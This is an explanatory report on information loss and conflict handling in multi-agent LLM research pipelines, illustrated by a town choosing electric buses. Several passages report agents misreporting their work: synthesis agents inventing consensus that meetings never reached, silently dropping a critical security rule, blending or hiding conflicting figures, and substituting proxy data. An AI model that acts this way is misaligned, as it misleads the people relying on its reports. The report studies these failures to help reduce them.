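When a whole message disappears, the next agent usually has nothing to work on, so the run stops or times out. A shortened message is harder to notice because it still looks normal. In one run on the forum website, the worker's message reached the verifier without three required pieces of evidence. The verifier accepted it, the system recorded no problem, and the run failed although its answer matched the expected one. Similarly, in the town's pipeline, a winter-range report that arrived without its temperatures and sources would look like a normal, somewhat thin report.

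### When an extra path helps

Across all the faults in the main experiment, the flat layout succeeded in 53.0% of its runs, compared with 3.3% for the sequential layout and 3.2% for the hierarchical one. Some tasks fail even without a fault, so Zhou and colleagues separately analyzed the cases where the matching fault-free run had succeeded. In those cases, faults caused 96.5–97.2% of runs to fail in the sequential and hierarchical layouts, and 36.8–61.6% in the flat one, depending on the model.

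Much of this advantage follows from where the faults occurred. Five of the six kinds of fault in the main experiment affected the worker's evidence on its way to the next agent, and the extra path carried a copy taken before the interception. When the evidence message went missing, the flat layout's success rate was about 66.5 percentage points higher than the others'. When the program changed the message's meaning, the gain was 41 to 42 points. When the fault came earlier, in the request to the worker or in the results from its tools, the gain was under 0.7 points. The extra path then had nothing better to carry, because a worker that never receives its request produces no evidence, and one that receives a damaged tool result sends conclusions based on it down both paths.

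In the town's case, if an intermediate summary dropped the 30% figure, an extra path from the winter-range worker to the final agent would still deliver it. The extra path wouldn't help if the brief never reached the worker, or if the worker had misread 30% as 3%.

Agents sometimes recovered from an earlier fault by searching again. On the shop's administration pages, the worker gathers data in a loop. In 110 runs with DeepSeek in the sequential and hierarchical layouts, the program removed one observation from that loop. The worker obtained a later table of data in 82 of these runs, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. When the final evidence went missing instead, the loop had already ended, no agent searched again, and all 110 runs failed.

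The effect also depended on the task. In the flat layout, changing the meaning of the evidence made 99.6% of the shopping runs fail but only 3.1% of the software repairs. Deleting part of the evidence made 53.0% of the shopping runs fail, along with all of the software repairs, which needed explicit evidence for the final decision. Testing robustness on only one kind of task could therefore lead a developer to choose the wrong protection.

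Switching to another model helped much less than adding the path. In 1,408 matched cases, switching models fixed between 0.2% and 4.5% of the failures, while the flat layout fixed 19.3% to 27.0%. But the path mainly removed failures that somebody would have noticed. Among runs with complete records, 17.6% failed silently in the sequential layout and 16.6% in the flat one. Because other failures fell so sharply, silent ones made up just over half of those that remained.

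### What the protections recovered

Zhou and colleagues then tested two protections in a further 1,098 runs. The first resends lost messages and ignores duplicates. The second checks whether the evidence is complete and consistent, and fetches it again if it is not. Of the 106 failures that occurred without protection, the first recovered 67.9% and the second recovered the remaining 32.1%. Neither could recover the failures that the other did, because resending does not fix a message that arrived on time with a piece missing, and an evidence check cannot carry out a request that never arrived.

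With both protections on, every run in this test succeeded under each of the five faults. Tasks on the forum website were harder to rescue. There, the evidence check raised success from 44.4% to 77.8% after partial messages and from 33.3% to 77.8% after changes of meaning. These tasks also succeeded 77.8% of the time without any fault, so the check undid the damage from the faults but did not fix the agents' other mistakes.

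The check also exposed errors that did not show in the final score. In one set of flat runs, every run succeeded despite the faults, but in 97.2% of them an agent had accepted wrong evidence. The extra path had supplied the right evidence in time for the decision. The check stopped agents from accepting the wrong evidence, though the score stayed the same. This would matter in a pipeline that reused the intermediate results for something else.

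Fetching evidence again works only if the new copy is sound. The researchers tested this by letting the same fault affect more and more of the routes, with 18 runs for each combination:

| Where the fault struck | Sequential, successes without → with protection | Flat, successes without → with protection |
|---|---|---|
| First delivery of the evidence | 0 → 18 | 18 → 18 |
| First delivery and the repeat deliveries | 0 → 0 | 18 → 18 |
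| Every route for the evidence | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Resending corrupted evidence repeats the corruption, so the worker has to fetch the evidence again from the source. A system that did this only after a failed check made 15.4% fewer web requests in fault-free sequential runs than one that always fetched evidence twice, and 13.3% fewer in flat runs, with the same success rate. The saving depends on a check that can recognize complete evidence. The brief for the town's winter-range worker lists four details to include with each figure, so a program could check for those four fields.

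## How much of what the agents find reaches the final answer?

The town's winter-range worker reads forty documents and writes three paragraphs. If the paragraphs come only from those documents, they cannot contain more information about the right answer than the documents do, though they may be easier to use. This is the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, which Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply to agents. Let *A* be the correct answer, *X* everything a single agent could read, and *M* the messages that workers write from *X*. Then

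*I*(*A*; *X*) ≥ *I*(*A*; *M*)

Here *I* is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The best possible decision from the documents is at least as good as the best from the summary, because anyone who has the documents could write the same summary and decide from that.

A real model may not make the best possible decision from the information it has. With forty documents in its context, it might overlook the 30% loss of range that a three-paragraph summary would make obvious. As Tran and Kiela note, the inequality does not show whether a good summary is better than a long text that the model reads badly. *PACE* (2026) gives two conditions under which the argument counts against using several agents: both designs have the same budget of reasoning tokens, and the single agent reasons as well over a long context as over a short one. The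 argument is also weaker when workers run their own searches, because their messages can contain material that the single agent never had.

### A model of what survives

The inequality gives no estimate of how much a pipeline loses. Rong He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, estimates this with a simple model. A task needs *N* findings, which are separate pieces of information such as a price or a measured range. Each agent takes in *b* items, writes a summary and passes it up a level, until the top agent, the root, writes the answer. Retention, *r*(*b*), is the probability that any one of the *b* items survives into the summary:

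```
r(b) = C · b^(−δ)
```

*C* is the chance that an item survives when it is the only one, and δ determines how quickly an item's chance of surviving falls as the number of items grows. The yield, *Y*, is the average number of findings that reach the answer.

With one level, a single agent reads all *N* findings. With *k* levels, each agent takes in *b* = *N*^(1/*k*) items, and a finding has to survive *k* summaries:

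```
one level:     Y = N · r(N)    =  C · N^(1−δ)

k levels:      Y = N · r(b)^k  =  C^k · N · b^(−δk)
                               =  C^k · N^(1−δ)        since b^k = N

with briefs:   Y = C^k · μ^(k−1) · N^(1−δ)
```

The last line adds μ, the chance that a worker's output matches what its brief asked for, once for each level below the root.

Splitting the findings among smaller contexts doesn't help more of them survive. If δ is 0.34, the value He measured, and we ignore *C* and μ, each finding has a 21% chance of surviving crowding when one agent reads 100 findings. If ten workers read ten findings each, the chance rises to 46%, but each finding must then survive a second summary, in which the root merges the ten reports. That chance is also 46%, so the combined chance is again 21%. Each extra level therefore only multiplies the yield by *C* and μ, which are both below 1.

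The one exception is when an agent can summarize up to, say, eight items and keep nearly everything, but loses a lot beyond that. Retention then no longer follows the formula, and several levels of small groups can preserve more than one large group.

### Where the constants come from

The paper by He estimates δ from 600 recorded runs of one deep-research agent, which searched the web and then chose pages to open. The data include 98,768 search results, with a record of how many results the context already held when each one arrived and whether the agent ever opened the page. Results that arrive late have fewer chances of being opened, so the paper compares only results with a similar number of page openings still to come. Among those with 6 to 12 openings left, the agent opened 11.5% of the results that arrived when the context held 5 to 15 results, and 3.0% when it held 250 or more. Across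 all groups, the fit gives δ = 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.38). The formula is only approximate, though. In the two groups with the most openings left, the share of results opened rose again in the fullest contexts.

*C* comes from 16,082 search steps in the same runs. A result counted as kept if the agent's next turn mentioned its address or the distinctive words of its title. In 550 steps the search returned a single result, and the agent kept it 57.1% of the time, so *C* = 0.571. This is a poor substitute for measuring workers' reports. The agent was continuing its own search and could return later to a result it had not mentioned, whereas a worker writes its report for another agent and might keep more. The full set of steps also shows a different effect of crowding. When a search returned between 5 and 41 results, the agent mentioned about a third of them, however many there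 were.

To estimate μ, He used 1,012 runs from the MAST collection, in which annotators had marked coordination failures between agents. If each brief goes wrong independently with probability *q*, at least one of *h* briefs goes wrong with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*h*. He estimated *q* from how the failure rate rose with the number of handoffs within each framework. This gave *q* = 0.061, about one brief in sixteen, and μ = 0.939. However, the rise was statistically clear in only one of the five frameworks, and in three the number of handoffs hardly varied. Runs that go wrong also tend to repeat steps and log more handoffs, which distorts the estimate.

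The loss from briefs was in the same range in a separate count. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can build AI agents, with an orchestrator that delegates the coding. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the orchestrator had a detail that the job required, such as the name of a data field, but never included it in its calls to workers. A build can involve several briefs, so the rate per brief may be lower. However, the count leaves out details that the orchestrator passed on too late.

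### One hundred findings

With these constants, a task with 100 findings gives:

| Levels | Items the root takes in | Findings that reach the answer | Chance that the root takes in no wrong item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 11.9 | 13% |
| 2 | 10 | 6.4 | 82% |
| 3 | about 5 | 3.4 | 91% |

Each extra level loses 46% of the findings that would otherwise have arrived. In return, the root takes in fewer items and so fewer errors. This matters because the root's context lasts for the whole task, while a worker's context disappears when the worker finishes. If each item is wrong with probability ε, the root avoids every error with probability (1 − ε)^(*N*^(1/*k*)), where *N* is the number of findings and *k* is the number of levels. The last column uses ε = 2%. At that rate, the product of this probability and the yield is highest with two levels for 100 findings and three for 10,000.

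The formula probably exaggerates the benefit. It assumes that one wrong item ruins the answer, which He concedes is too harsh. It also gives a worker's summary the same error rate as a single finding, although a summary of ten findings can inherit a mistake from any of them. The town's budget, for example, would carry the brochure's 5% into the root's context.

Extra levels can also save money. An agent rereads its growing context at every step, so its costs rise faster than the number of findings. In 6,567 recorded coding sessions, the number of input tokens grew in proportion to the number of steps raised to the power of 1.39. Workers with short contexts avoid part of this cost, so a two-level system can collect more findings for the same money. The two designs break even at a budget that lets a single agent collect 403 findings. By He's formulas, a two-level system can collect about 1,040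 findings on that budget, but about 30 reach the answer in either design. Two levels do better on larger tasks, but most of the recorded sessions were far smaller. The median session had 22 tool results in Anthropic's Claude Code and 40 in OpenAI's Codex.

A single level isn't always possible. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) points out that an agent with a context window of *W* tokens can read at most *W*/*m* messages of *m* tokens each. With a 200,000-token window and 2,000-token reports, the root can read at most 100 reports. A larger team needs an intermediate level, even if that level loses information.

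### Did the answer need what it lost?

Yield, as He defines it, counts every discarded item as a loss, even if the agent had no use for it. If five of the town's search results give the same bus price, a good report needs only one of them. A fairer test would count only the findings judged important in advance.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DRBench Pro*, used Wikipedia to build trees of linked topics and wrote research questions about parts of each tree. Each link became a hidden criterion for whether a report covered the relationship between the two topics. They then ran seven models through the same research pipeline on 24 questions and compared the material each model retrieved with the report it wrote.

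The reports failed to fully meet 47.0% of the criteria that the retrieved material had fully met. Qwen3.8 Max kept the most (65.6%) and Qwen3.7 Plus the least (36.4%). Depending on the model, reports kept 66% to 90% of the relationships that directly involved the main topic, but only 16% to 46% of those three links away from it. In the town's report, the 30% loss of range would be more likely to appear than the type of heating those buses used.

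Many relevant findings are therefore lost too, although the share is much smaller than the 88% that He's formula gives for one agent with 100 findings. This suggests that much of what the formula counts as lost was not needed. Some of the omissions that Huang and colleagues counted may also have been reasonable, since the models' reports averaged between 630 and 2,300 words and had to leave something out.

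He's comparison of levels also holds *N* fixed, but a larger system may find more. Huang and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Flash in LangChain's Open Deep Research, where it made 134 successful searches per question, compared with 10 in their own pipeline. Its coverage score rose from 45.4% to 57.1%, but its reports were also five times as long, so the extra searching may explain only part of the gain. Still, a pipeline that loses half of the relevant findings can report more of them than one that loses none, if it collects more than twice as many.

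### Summaries of summaries

In He's model, each agent above the workers sees only the summaries from the level below. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) tested how much harm this repeated summarizing does, using 56 small text games with hidden rules. An agent that knew nothing about a game almost never reached the game's goal, while one given the rules in a note of at most 300 characters almost always did.

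In one condition, a single agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history. In another, a relay of eight agents played one round each, and each agent left the next a note of at most 300 characters. All six models learned less in the relay, which lost between 19% and 48% of what the single agent gained from its history.

Liu then changed one thing at a time. These are the results for GPT-6.1 Sol on the ten games where it lost most:

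| What each new agent received | Average score out of 5, last four rounds |
|---|---|
| A note written from the previous note and one round of play | 1.65 |
| A note written from the full record of all rounds so far | 3.47 |
| The full record itself | 4.29 |
| No new agent: one agent played every round | 4.24 |

Changing the agent did not lower the score, since a newcomer with the full record did as well as the agent that had played every round. Compressing the record into 300 characters lowered the score by 0.82 points. Writing each note from the previous note lowered it by a further 1.82 points, or 70% of the total loss. Asking the writers to keep a ledger of confirmed, excluded and open points did not improve the relay's score, which was then 1.57. Lengthening the notes to 1,500 characters raised the ordinary relay's score to 3.83.

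The agents in this test had to work out the rules over several rounds, so an agent writing a note could easily leave out an observation whose importance only became clear later. Correct facts usually survived once they were in a note, and GPT-6.1 Sol carried 89% of them into the next one. A bus price is closer to a stated fact than to an unexplained clue, so agents doing ordinary research may lose less than the agents in these games did. In both cases, Liu's advice is useful: a system should store the original record, for instance in shared files, and give it to whichever agent writes the next summary.

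A short note can work better than a long context. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, asked a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, to track an account balance over a series of transactions. In one version, a single agent handled every transaction in one conversation. In the other, a fresh agent took over after every five transactions, with a note that gave the balance, any amounts on hold and the last twelve transactions. After 20 transactions, the single agent had the right balance in 49% of runs and the chain of agents in 64%. After 50, it was 4% and 18%, and after 100, 0% and 10%.

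The single agent did worse because its error rate per transaction rose from 2.7% in a short context to 71% in a long one. The notes lost very little because the instructions specified which numbers the next agent would need. In 100 trial handoffs, 99 of the notes preserved the balance. This fits He's exception for nearly lossless summaries. But a research orchestrator can rarely list in advance exactly which facts the synthesis will need.

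Losses also depend on how the agents are connected. In *AgentCollabBench*, Mazumder, Dipta and colleagues (2026) gave one agent a unique identifier, such as the name of a data source, and recorded how far it travelled through the team. On average it covered 94.0% of the distance with Qwen 3.5 and 62.6% with Llama 3.1 8B. The pattern of connections explained between 7% and 40% of the variance. Agents that merged several inputs tended to drop details that came from only one of them. The 30% figure in the town's pipeline is also a detail from only one input.

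Counting the items that survive can miss requirements that have been weakened. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* that a handoff can turn a condition the next agent had to meet before acting into a caveat it could acknowledge and set aside. For example, a second grid worker might report that the town must strengthen the depot's power connection before any electric bus arrives. If the final report only lists grid capacity among the points to consider, the topic is still there, but the town could order the buses too early.

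### When each agent holds part of the evidence

Some findings point to the right answer only when combined. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts everyone knows favour a wrong option and the facts that point to the right one are divided among group members. Human groups tend to discuss what they all already know and neglect what only one member knows, according to research that *Consilience* (2026) reviews.

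*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested groups of agents on 65 such tasks. In one, four agents choose where to send people in an emergency. They all know that one town can be reached by bridge and another by tunnel, that both have help ready, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to a third site on a hill. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't: the river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, or a huge fire is blocking the truck. The hill is the right choice, but no agent can tell this from its own facts.

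Across 15 models, the groups were right 30.1% of the time after discussion. Single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. To find out why, Li and colleagues changed how the agents communicated on 18 of the tasks:

| Form of communication | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Discussion, with an extra agent that summarizes each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
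| Each agent gives one or two relevant facts and an objection to the leading option, then weighs the evidence and votes | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each agent states everything it knows in the first round | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The main problem was that agents did not mention the facts they had, since they could combine the facts once they had them. The summarizing agent helped less because it could only repeat what others had said. Larger groups did worse. In a separate test with GPT-4.1, discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven.

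Workers in a research pipeline usually report once rather than discuss their findings, so a developer can get close to the result in the last row of the table by asking them to report everything they found. Asking only for a conclusion can cause the same failure as ordinary discussion. The winter-range worker might answer that electric buses cope with the cold, since most towns in its sources kept their timetables. It could treat the 30% as a minor detail because it has no information about the town's 200 km route.

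Agents have more trouble sharing everything they know when each holds a lot of data. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divided data among 2 to 100 agents and set 30 computing tasks, from finding the largest number to sorting a list. A run succeeded only if every agent submitted the right answer, which is a stricter requirement than in a research pipeline, where one agent writes the report. DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the three models tested, succeeded 36.9% of the time.

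Single agents that received all the data did better than teams. With GPT-OSS-120B, pairs of agents solved 82.0% of the simplest tasks, and a single agent solved 96.7%. On the hardest tasks, teams of 50 solved none, while a single agent with the same amount of data solved 26.7%. The single agent had scored 80.0% with only two agents' worth of data, so large amounts of data lowered its score even without handoffs.

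The researchers found three kinds of failure, and some runs had more than one. In 37.2% of the runs they analyzed, agents submitted an answer before they had gathered enough data. One agent had contacted only 28 of 100 agents. In 29.9%, the agents did not agree on an answer, and one team of 100 submitted 12 different ones. In 28.6%, agents had all the data but miscalculated. The disagreements matter less in a research pipeline, where a single agent writes the answer. Ordinary software can prevent many of the other failures. A join node stops the synthesis from starting too early, and a code tool can do the arithmetic.

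## How can a synthesis hide conflicts and gaps?

Suppose every finding of the town's four workers reaches the agent that writes the synthesis. It receives the bus operator's 30% loss of range in winter, a cost estimate that relies on the brochure's 5%, a report on towns that have already switched, and nothing from the grid worker. It could write this:

> Electric buses lose some range in winter, typically 5% to 30%. Other towns have nevertheless made the change. A fleet of 40 buses would cover all current routes. We recommend replacing the diesel buses, subject to the usual arrangements for charging.

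Or it could write this:

> Our two figures for winter range differ. A bus operator in a cold region measured a loss of 30%, while a manufacturer's brochure lists 5%. A bus that covers 250 km on a mild day would cover either 175 km or about 238 km in winter, and the longest daily route is 200 km. The estimate of 40 buses is based on the brochure's figure and may be too low. We have no findings on the power grid, because the worker assigned to it reached its time limit. The town should settle both points before it orders any buses.

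The first version includes both range figures but presents them as the two ends of a normal spread. The town therefore can't tell that one figure was measured and the other advertised, or that the fleet of 40 depends on the advertised one. The phrase "usual arrangements for charging" hides the missing grid study.

### Blend, choose, drop or report

A synthesis agent can do four things with a conflict:

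| Action | What the town reads | What the town can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Blend | Range falls by about 17.5% | No source gives this figure |
| Choose | Range falls by 30% | Another source disagrees |
| Drop | Nothing about winter range | Winter affects the decision |
| Report | Both figures, with their sources | |

Blending the two figures is particularly harmful here because the resulting loss of 17.5% leaves a range of 206 km, just enough for the longest route, while the only measured loss leaves too little. The agent can reasonably choose one figure if it has a good reason, such as trusting an operator's measurements over a sales brochure. It can also report both figures and explain its choice. That takes space, so a long report can do this only for conflicts that could change the decision.

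Agents sometimes choose the figure that is easiest to use. *DRNOISE* (2026) keeps the truthful records and adds one ordinary-looking document that directly states a conflicting value. The agents it tested did not consistently check that value against the records. The town's brochure is similarly easy to use because it gives a finished percentage, while an operator's logs would need analysis.

A synthesis can drop a point even when a worker agent stresses it. Mazumder and colleagues describe a run in which one agent labelled as a critical security constraint the rule that all software packages had to come from an approved private store. The agent that merged this output with another output wrote complete instructions for installing the software but left the rule out.

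### How often do answers disclose a conflict?

Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, audited 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. All of them had already passed a check of the final answer. The audit asks up to six questions in order and stops at the first failure:

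1. Does the main claim cite a relevant document?
2. Do at least two cited sources support it?
3. Are those sources independent, or do they repeat one original?
4. If the sources conflict, does the answer acknowledge it?
5. Does the answer attribute each position to its source? (If there is no conflict, does it avoid overstating or understating what the sources agree on?)
6. Does it weigh the conflicting sources by authority, date and internal consistency?

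At the fourth question, 32 answers failed because they did not acknowledge a conflict. That is 12.5% of all answers, but 22% of those that reached this question, because 112 had failed earlier. Most of the earlier failures (85) cited sources that were not independent. Citing such sources can also distort a conflict. If another worker found the 5% on a dealer's website that had copied the brochure, the synthesis agent might count two sources for 5% and one for 30%.

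Zhao and colleagues then trained a small model to grade answers on these questions, and used its grades as the reward for training another model to write answers from a fixed set of documents. On 512 test questions, the share of answers that passed the fourth question rose from 19.1% to 40.2%. Most of the improvement came from better citation, as the number of answers that failed the first question fell from 186 to 20. Among answers that reached the fourth question, the share that missed a conflict fell only from 39% to 35%.

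An older audit, *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), gave deep-research products debate questions and counted an answer as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for and one against. By this lenient standard, 54.7% of answers from GPT-5's deep-research mode were one-sided, as were 63.1% from YouChat's and 94.8% from Copilot's. The products have changed since then, and the measure doesn't distinguish an agent that found the other side and dropped it from one that never looked for it. Checking the citations would not show which happened, because an answer can cite its sources accurately and still rely on an unrepresentative sample of the evidence (*Search Shapes Conclusions*, 2026).

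### Blended answers against selected ones

Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, compared blending with choosing. They set 42 tasks in seven categories, including coding, fiction, ethics, mathematics and summarization. Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered every task. The researchers then turned the three answers into one in three different ways, and judges compared each result with an answer from a single call to Claude Opus. The table gives the share of comparisons that the team's answer won, with a tie counting as half a win:

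| How three answers became one | Original judges | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| A panel of other models chose the best | 81.0% | 61.1% |
| The three agents voted for the best | 49.6% | 50.6% |
| Claude Sonnet blended all three | 17.9% | 31.2% |

The blended answers therefore lost about 82% of the time. The original judges had also chosen the winning answers in the first row, which probably inflated that row's score. Two judges not involved in the selection still preferred the single answer to the blended one about 69% of the time. Claude Sonnet, one of the original judges, usually preferred the single answer to its own blend.

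The paper explains the result with a simple model. Let *M* be the average quality of the team's answers and *O* the expected quality of the best one. The quality of the final answer is

*Q* = *s* · *O* + (1 − *s*) · *M*

where *s* measures how well the system selects, from 0 for a random choice to 1 for always finding the best. If a single strong model produces quality *B*, the team does better only when

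*s* > (*B* − *M*) / (*O* − *M*)

For example, if the team's answers average 6 points, the best one scores 9 and the single model's answer scores 8, then *s* must exceed two-thirds. A pilot study put this threshold at about 0.57. Maryanskyy and colleagues assume that blending has an *s* of about zero or less, because it dilutes the best answer with the others. Their results fit this explanation but don't test it, since the blended answers could also have lost because they were less coherent.

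The experiment tested only one round of synthesis, and it scored answers by the judges' preference, not by whether they were correct or disclosed disagreements. Every agent also answered the same complete task, whereas the town's workers each studied a different part. Choosing the best of their four reports might give the town an excellent account of bus prices but leave out the other parts. The finding is more relevant to a single disputed point, such as the range figure, on which the reports give competing answers.

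### When a synthesis weighs its sources well

Combining workers' reasoning can succeed where choosing one worker's answer would fail, when the workers hold pieces of the same argument. Liu and colleagues, whose method passes the workers' caches directly to the synthesis agent, describe a mathematics problem in which three workers gave three wrong answers, 2, 100 and 200. One of them had worked out that at least one of the three unknown numbers had to be 100. The synthesis agent used this step to complete the count and reach the correct answer, 601.

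In another case, the question was what a television character says in a video clip. One worker found the line through a web search, while the other two gave different answers. The synthesis agent compared how the workers had reached their answers and chose the line from the search, without further tool calls.

The synthesis agent can also return to the source. When three workers read a picture of sheet music and calculated different ages (3, 5 and 6), the agent tried to open the picture itself, but the file was missing. In another case, no worker had found a requested statistic, so the agent searched again, but the web page no longer existed.

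Liu and colleagues selected these cases as illustrations, so we can't infer from them how often a synthesis agent behaves this way. The prompt also matters because it instructed the agent to prefer the best-supported answer to the majority's, but to leave an answer unchecked if the workers agreed on it and it seemed plausible. If the agent was still uncertain, it had to give the most plausible answer, so it had no option to report an unresolved conflict.

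For the town, returning to the sources would mean opening the brochure and the operator's study to compare the temperatures and types of heating. This would take a few tool calls for each conflict. A check that relies on the model's memory would take less work but be less useful here. In *MAVEN* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis agent resolves contradictions by the strength of the evidence, and a "researcher" agent later checks the draft using only the model's memory, which is unlikely to include the winter range of a particular bus.

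### When a summary invents agreement

A synthesis agent can also report an agreement that the other agents never reached. *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus* (Masłowski and Chudziak, 2026) studied this in 90 simulated meetings of a crisis committee with a fixed budget. The researchers introduced shocks, such as conflicting measurements, to push the agents into deadlock. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote a summary. It was told to find a consensus and had no option to say that there was none. The researchers intended this to resemble decisions under time pressure, but it also makes invented agreement more likely.

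To measure the problem, they calculated the share of sentences in the summary that the record of the meeting supported:

provenance fidelity = supported sentences / all sentences

Gemini 3.1 Pro audited each sentence. The first drafts averaged 0.288 in meetings with severe conflict and 0.183 in those with mild conflict. The drafts did no better when the conflict was mild, so disagreement among the agents cannot be the only cause of the unsupported sentences.

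Masłowski and Chudziak then added a gate between the draft and the reader:

```
meeting record ──> draft ──> auditor checks every sentence
                     ^                   │
                     │                   ├── at least 95% supported ──> publish
                     │                   │
                     └── rewrite <───────┤

│

└── three attempts failed ──> divergence report
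```

Before each rewrite, the agent receives a list of the unsupported sentences. If the rewrite still fails, the system publishes a divergence report instead of an agreed recommendation, listing the unresolved claims and the sources in conflict. Rewriting raised the average score to 0.617 after severe conflict and 0.586 after mild conflict, still far below the 0.95 threshold. As a result, 75% of the severe cases and even 60% of the mild ones ended in a divergence report.

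In a study with 33 readers, mostly students and graduates, two-thirds found the ordinary summary more fluent and diplomatic. But for a meeting that had ended in deadlock, 75.8% considered the gated report more faithful to the evidence, and readers trusted it more on average (3.27 out of 5, compared with 2.45 for the ordinary summary). For a less difficult meeting, readers trusted the two about equally. Scoring summaries only on fluency could therefore favour the version that hides the conflict.

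The choice of auditor made a large difference. When Gemini 3 Flash both wrote and audited the summaries, it approved unsafe compromises 85.6% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same texts a score of 0.300. Because Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied both the feedback for the rewrites and the scores that measured their success, the improvement may partly reflect that model's standards. Masłowski and Chudziak acknowledge this circularity and call for comparison with human judgments.

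The gate would also miss both faults in the town's first synthesis. The brochure states a 5% loss, so a sentence that repeats this figure is supported. A summary that included the 5% but left out the 30% and the grid could still score a perfect 1.0, because the formula counts only the sentences in the summary.

### Merging opinions before writing

Another remedy is to have something other than the writing agent decide how to handle disagreements. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) tested this on film reviews in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*. A language model first records each critic's opinion on seven aspects, such as the plot and the pacing. A program then looks for the set of opinions with the smallest total distance from all the reviews, and averages the sets if several are equally close. A language model then turns the merged opinions into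 a paragraph.

The comparison method gives a model all the reviews and asks it to merge them as it writes. GPT-4.1 scored how clearly each summary showed the disagreements, from 1 to 10:

| Model that wrote the summary | Merges while writing | Receives merged opinions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3B | 1.18 | 6.42 |
| LLaMA 8B | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Qwen3 4B | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.13 |

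The two weakest models improved greatly, the Qwen models changed little, and GPT-5 did worse. Part of the weak models' gain may come from the first step, in which a much larger 72-billion-parameter model read the reviews for them. That step also adds computation, since the large model has to process every review.

The method suits opinions better than measurements. If half the critics like a film's pacing and half don't, "mixed" is an accurate summary. But the two range figures describe the same quantity, so they can't both be right for the town's winters. For any merged figure *x* between 5% and 30%, the total distance |*x* − 5| + |*x* − 30| is 25 points, so all these values are equally close. Averaging them gives 17.5%, the same misleading figure as before.

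### Listing the conflicts and keeping the sources

A system can list factual conflicts before any agent tries to resolve them. SIGMA, the system presented by He, He and colleagues (2026) in *Conflict-Aware Multi-Agent Reasoning via Signed Graph Modeling*, does this. If the agents' answers differ, a model labels each pair of responses as support, contradiction or uncertain. The system assesses the most doubtful pairs again and keeps a label of support or contradiction only if both assessments agree.

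Comparing every pair of responses matters because two responses can contradict each other even when both are compatible with a third. The town's fourth worker might report that other towns kept their timetables after buying extra buses. The unchanged timetables fit the brochure's 5% and the extra buses fit the operator's 30%, but the two figures still contradict each other. Checking every pair among *n* responses takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for four workers and 45 for ten.

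SIGMA also keeps exact quotations from responses that it does not pass on in full, and software checks that each quotation appears in its source. The agent that makes the final decision receives these quotations and the list of uncertain pairs. It doesn't receive the number of agents that held each view, which gives a correct minority a better chance. He and colleagues tested SIGMA on exam questions, mathematics and coding, where the output is a single answer. A developer would have to include the list of conflicts in the report itself to inform the town.

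Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose keeping such information for every important claim. An entry for the town might look like this:

```
claim:            40 buses are enough
supported by:     maker's brochure, 5% loss    (cost worker)
contradicted by:  operator's study, 30% loss   (winter-range worker)
status:           unresolved
```

An ordinary log would record that the workers opened both documents, but not that one of them contradicts the claim. Rasheed and colleagues note that adding a reviewer agent may not help, because it often works from the same evidence as the writer and checks only whether the text is consistent with itself. They suggest measuring how many claims are linked to evidence, whether the evidence supports them, whether conflicts are visible, and how much effort a person needs to check a claim. They have not measured how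 much this would improve reports.

### Three gaps that look alike

A subject can be missing from the report for several reasons. The orchestrator may never have assigned it, the worker may have failed, or the worker may have searched properly and found nothing. The reader sees the same silence in each case, but the remedy differs:

| Gap | Example | Where the evidence of it lies | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
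| Never assigned | Cost of replacing old batteries | The question covers it, but the plan doesn't | Assign a worker |
| Worker failed | Power grid | The plan lists it, but no report arrived | Run the worker again |
| Search found nothing | Winter tests of one particular bus model | The worker's report lists its searches | Ask the maker or arrange a test |

A report can also have a gap because the system obtained a finding but left it out, as the previous section described. *APTInvestBench* (2026), a test for agents that investigate cyberattacks, shows that a score alone cannot distinguish this from a failure to obtain the evidence. One system produced 22 reports that scored zero for citing the evidence behind the attackers' actions, but in 13 of them it had obtained sufficient evidence for at least one action. Another system produced 24 such reports and had obtained such evidence in only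 one. The first system mainly needs to preserve what it finds, while the second needs to search better.

When an agent reports that it found nothing, the thing may be absent or the agent may not have searched enough. In the database case of Liu and colleagues, a worker checked the table that would list programs blocking one another and found none, which was good evidence against that explanation. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that had to calculate the carbon footprint of argan oil. After one search failed to find how much energy the extraction uses, the agent substituted figures for rapeseed and coconut and never consulted the standard databases for such calculations. It disclosed the substitution among its limitations, but the calculation still lacked the data it needed.

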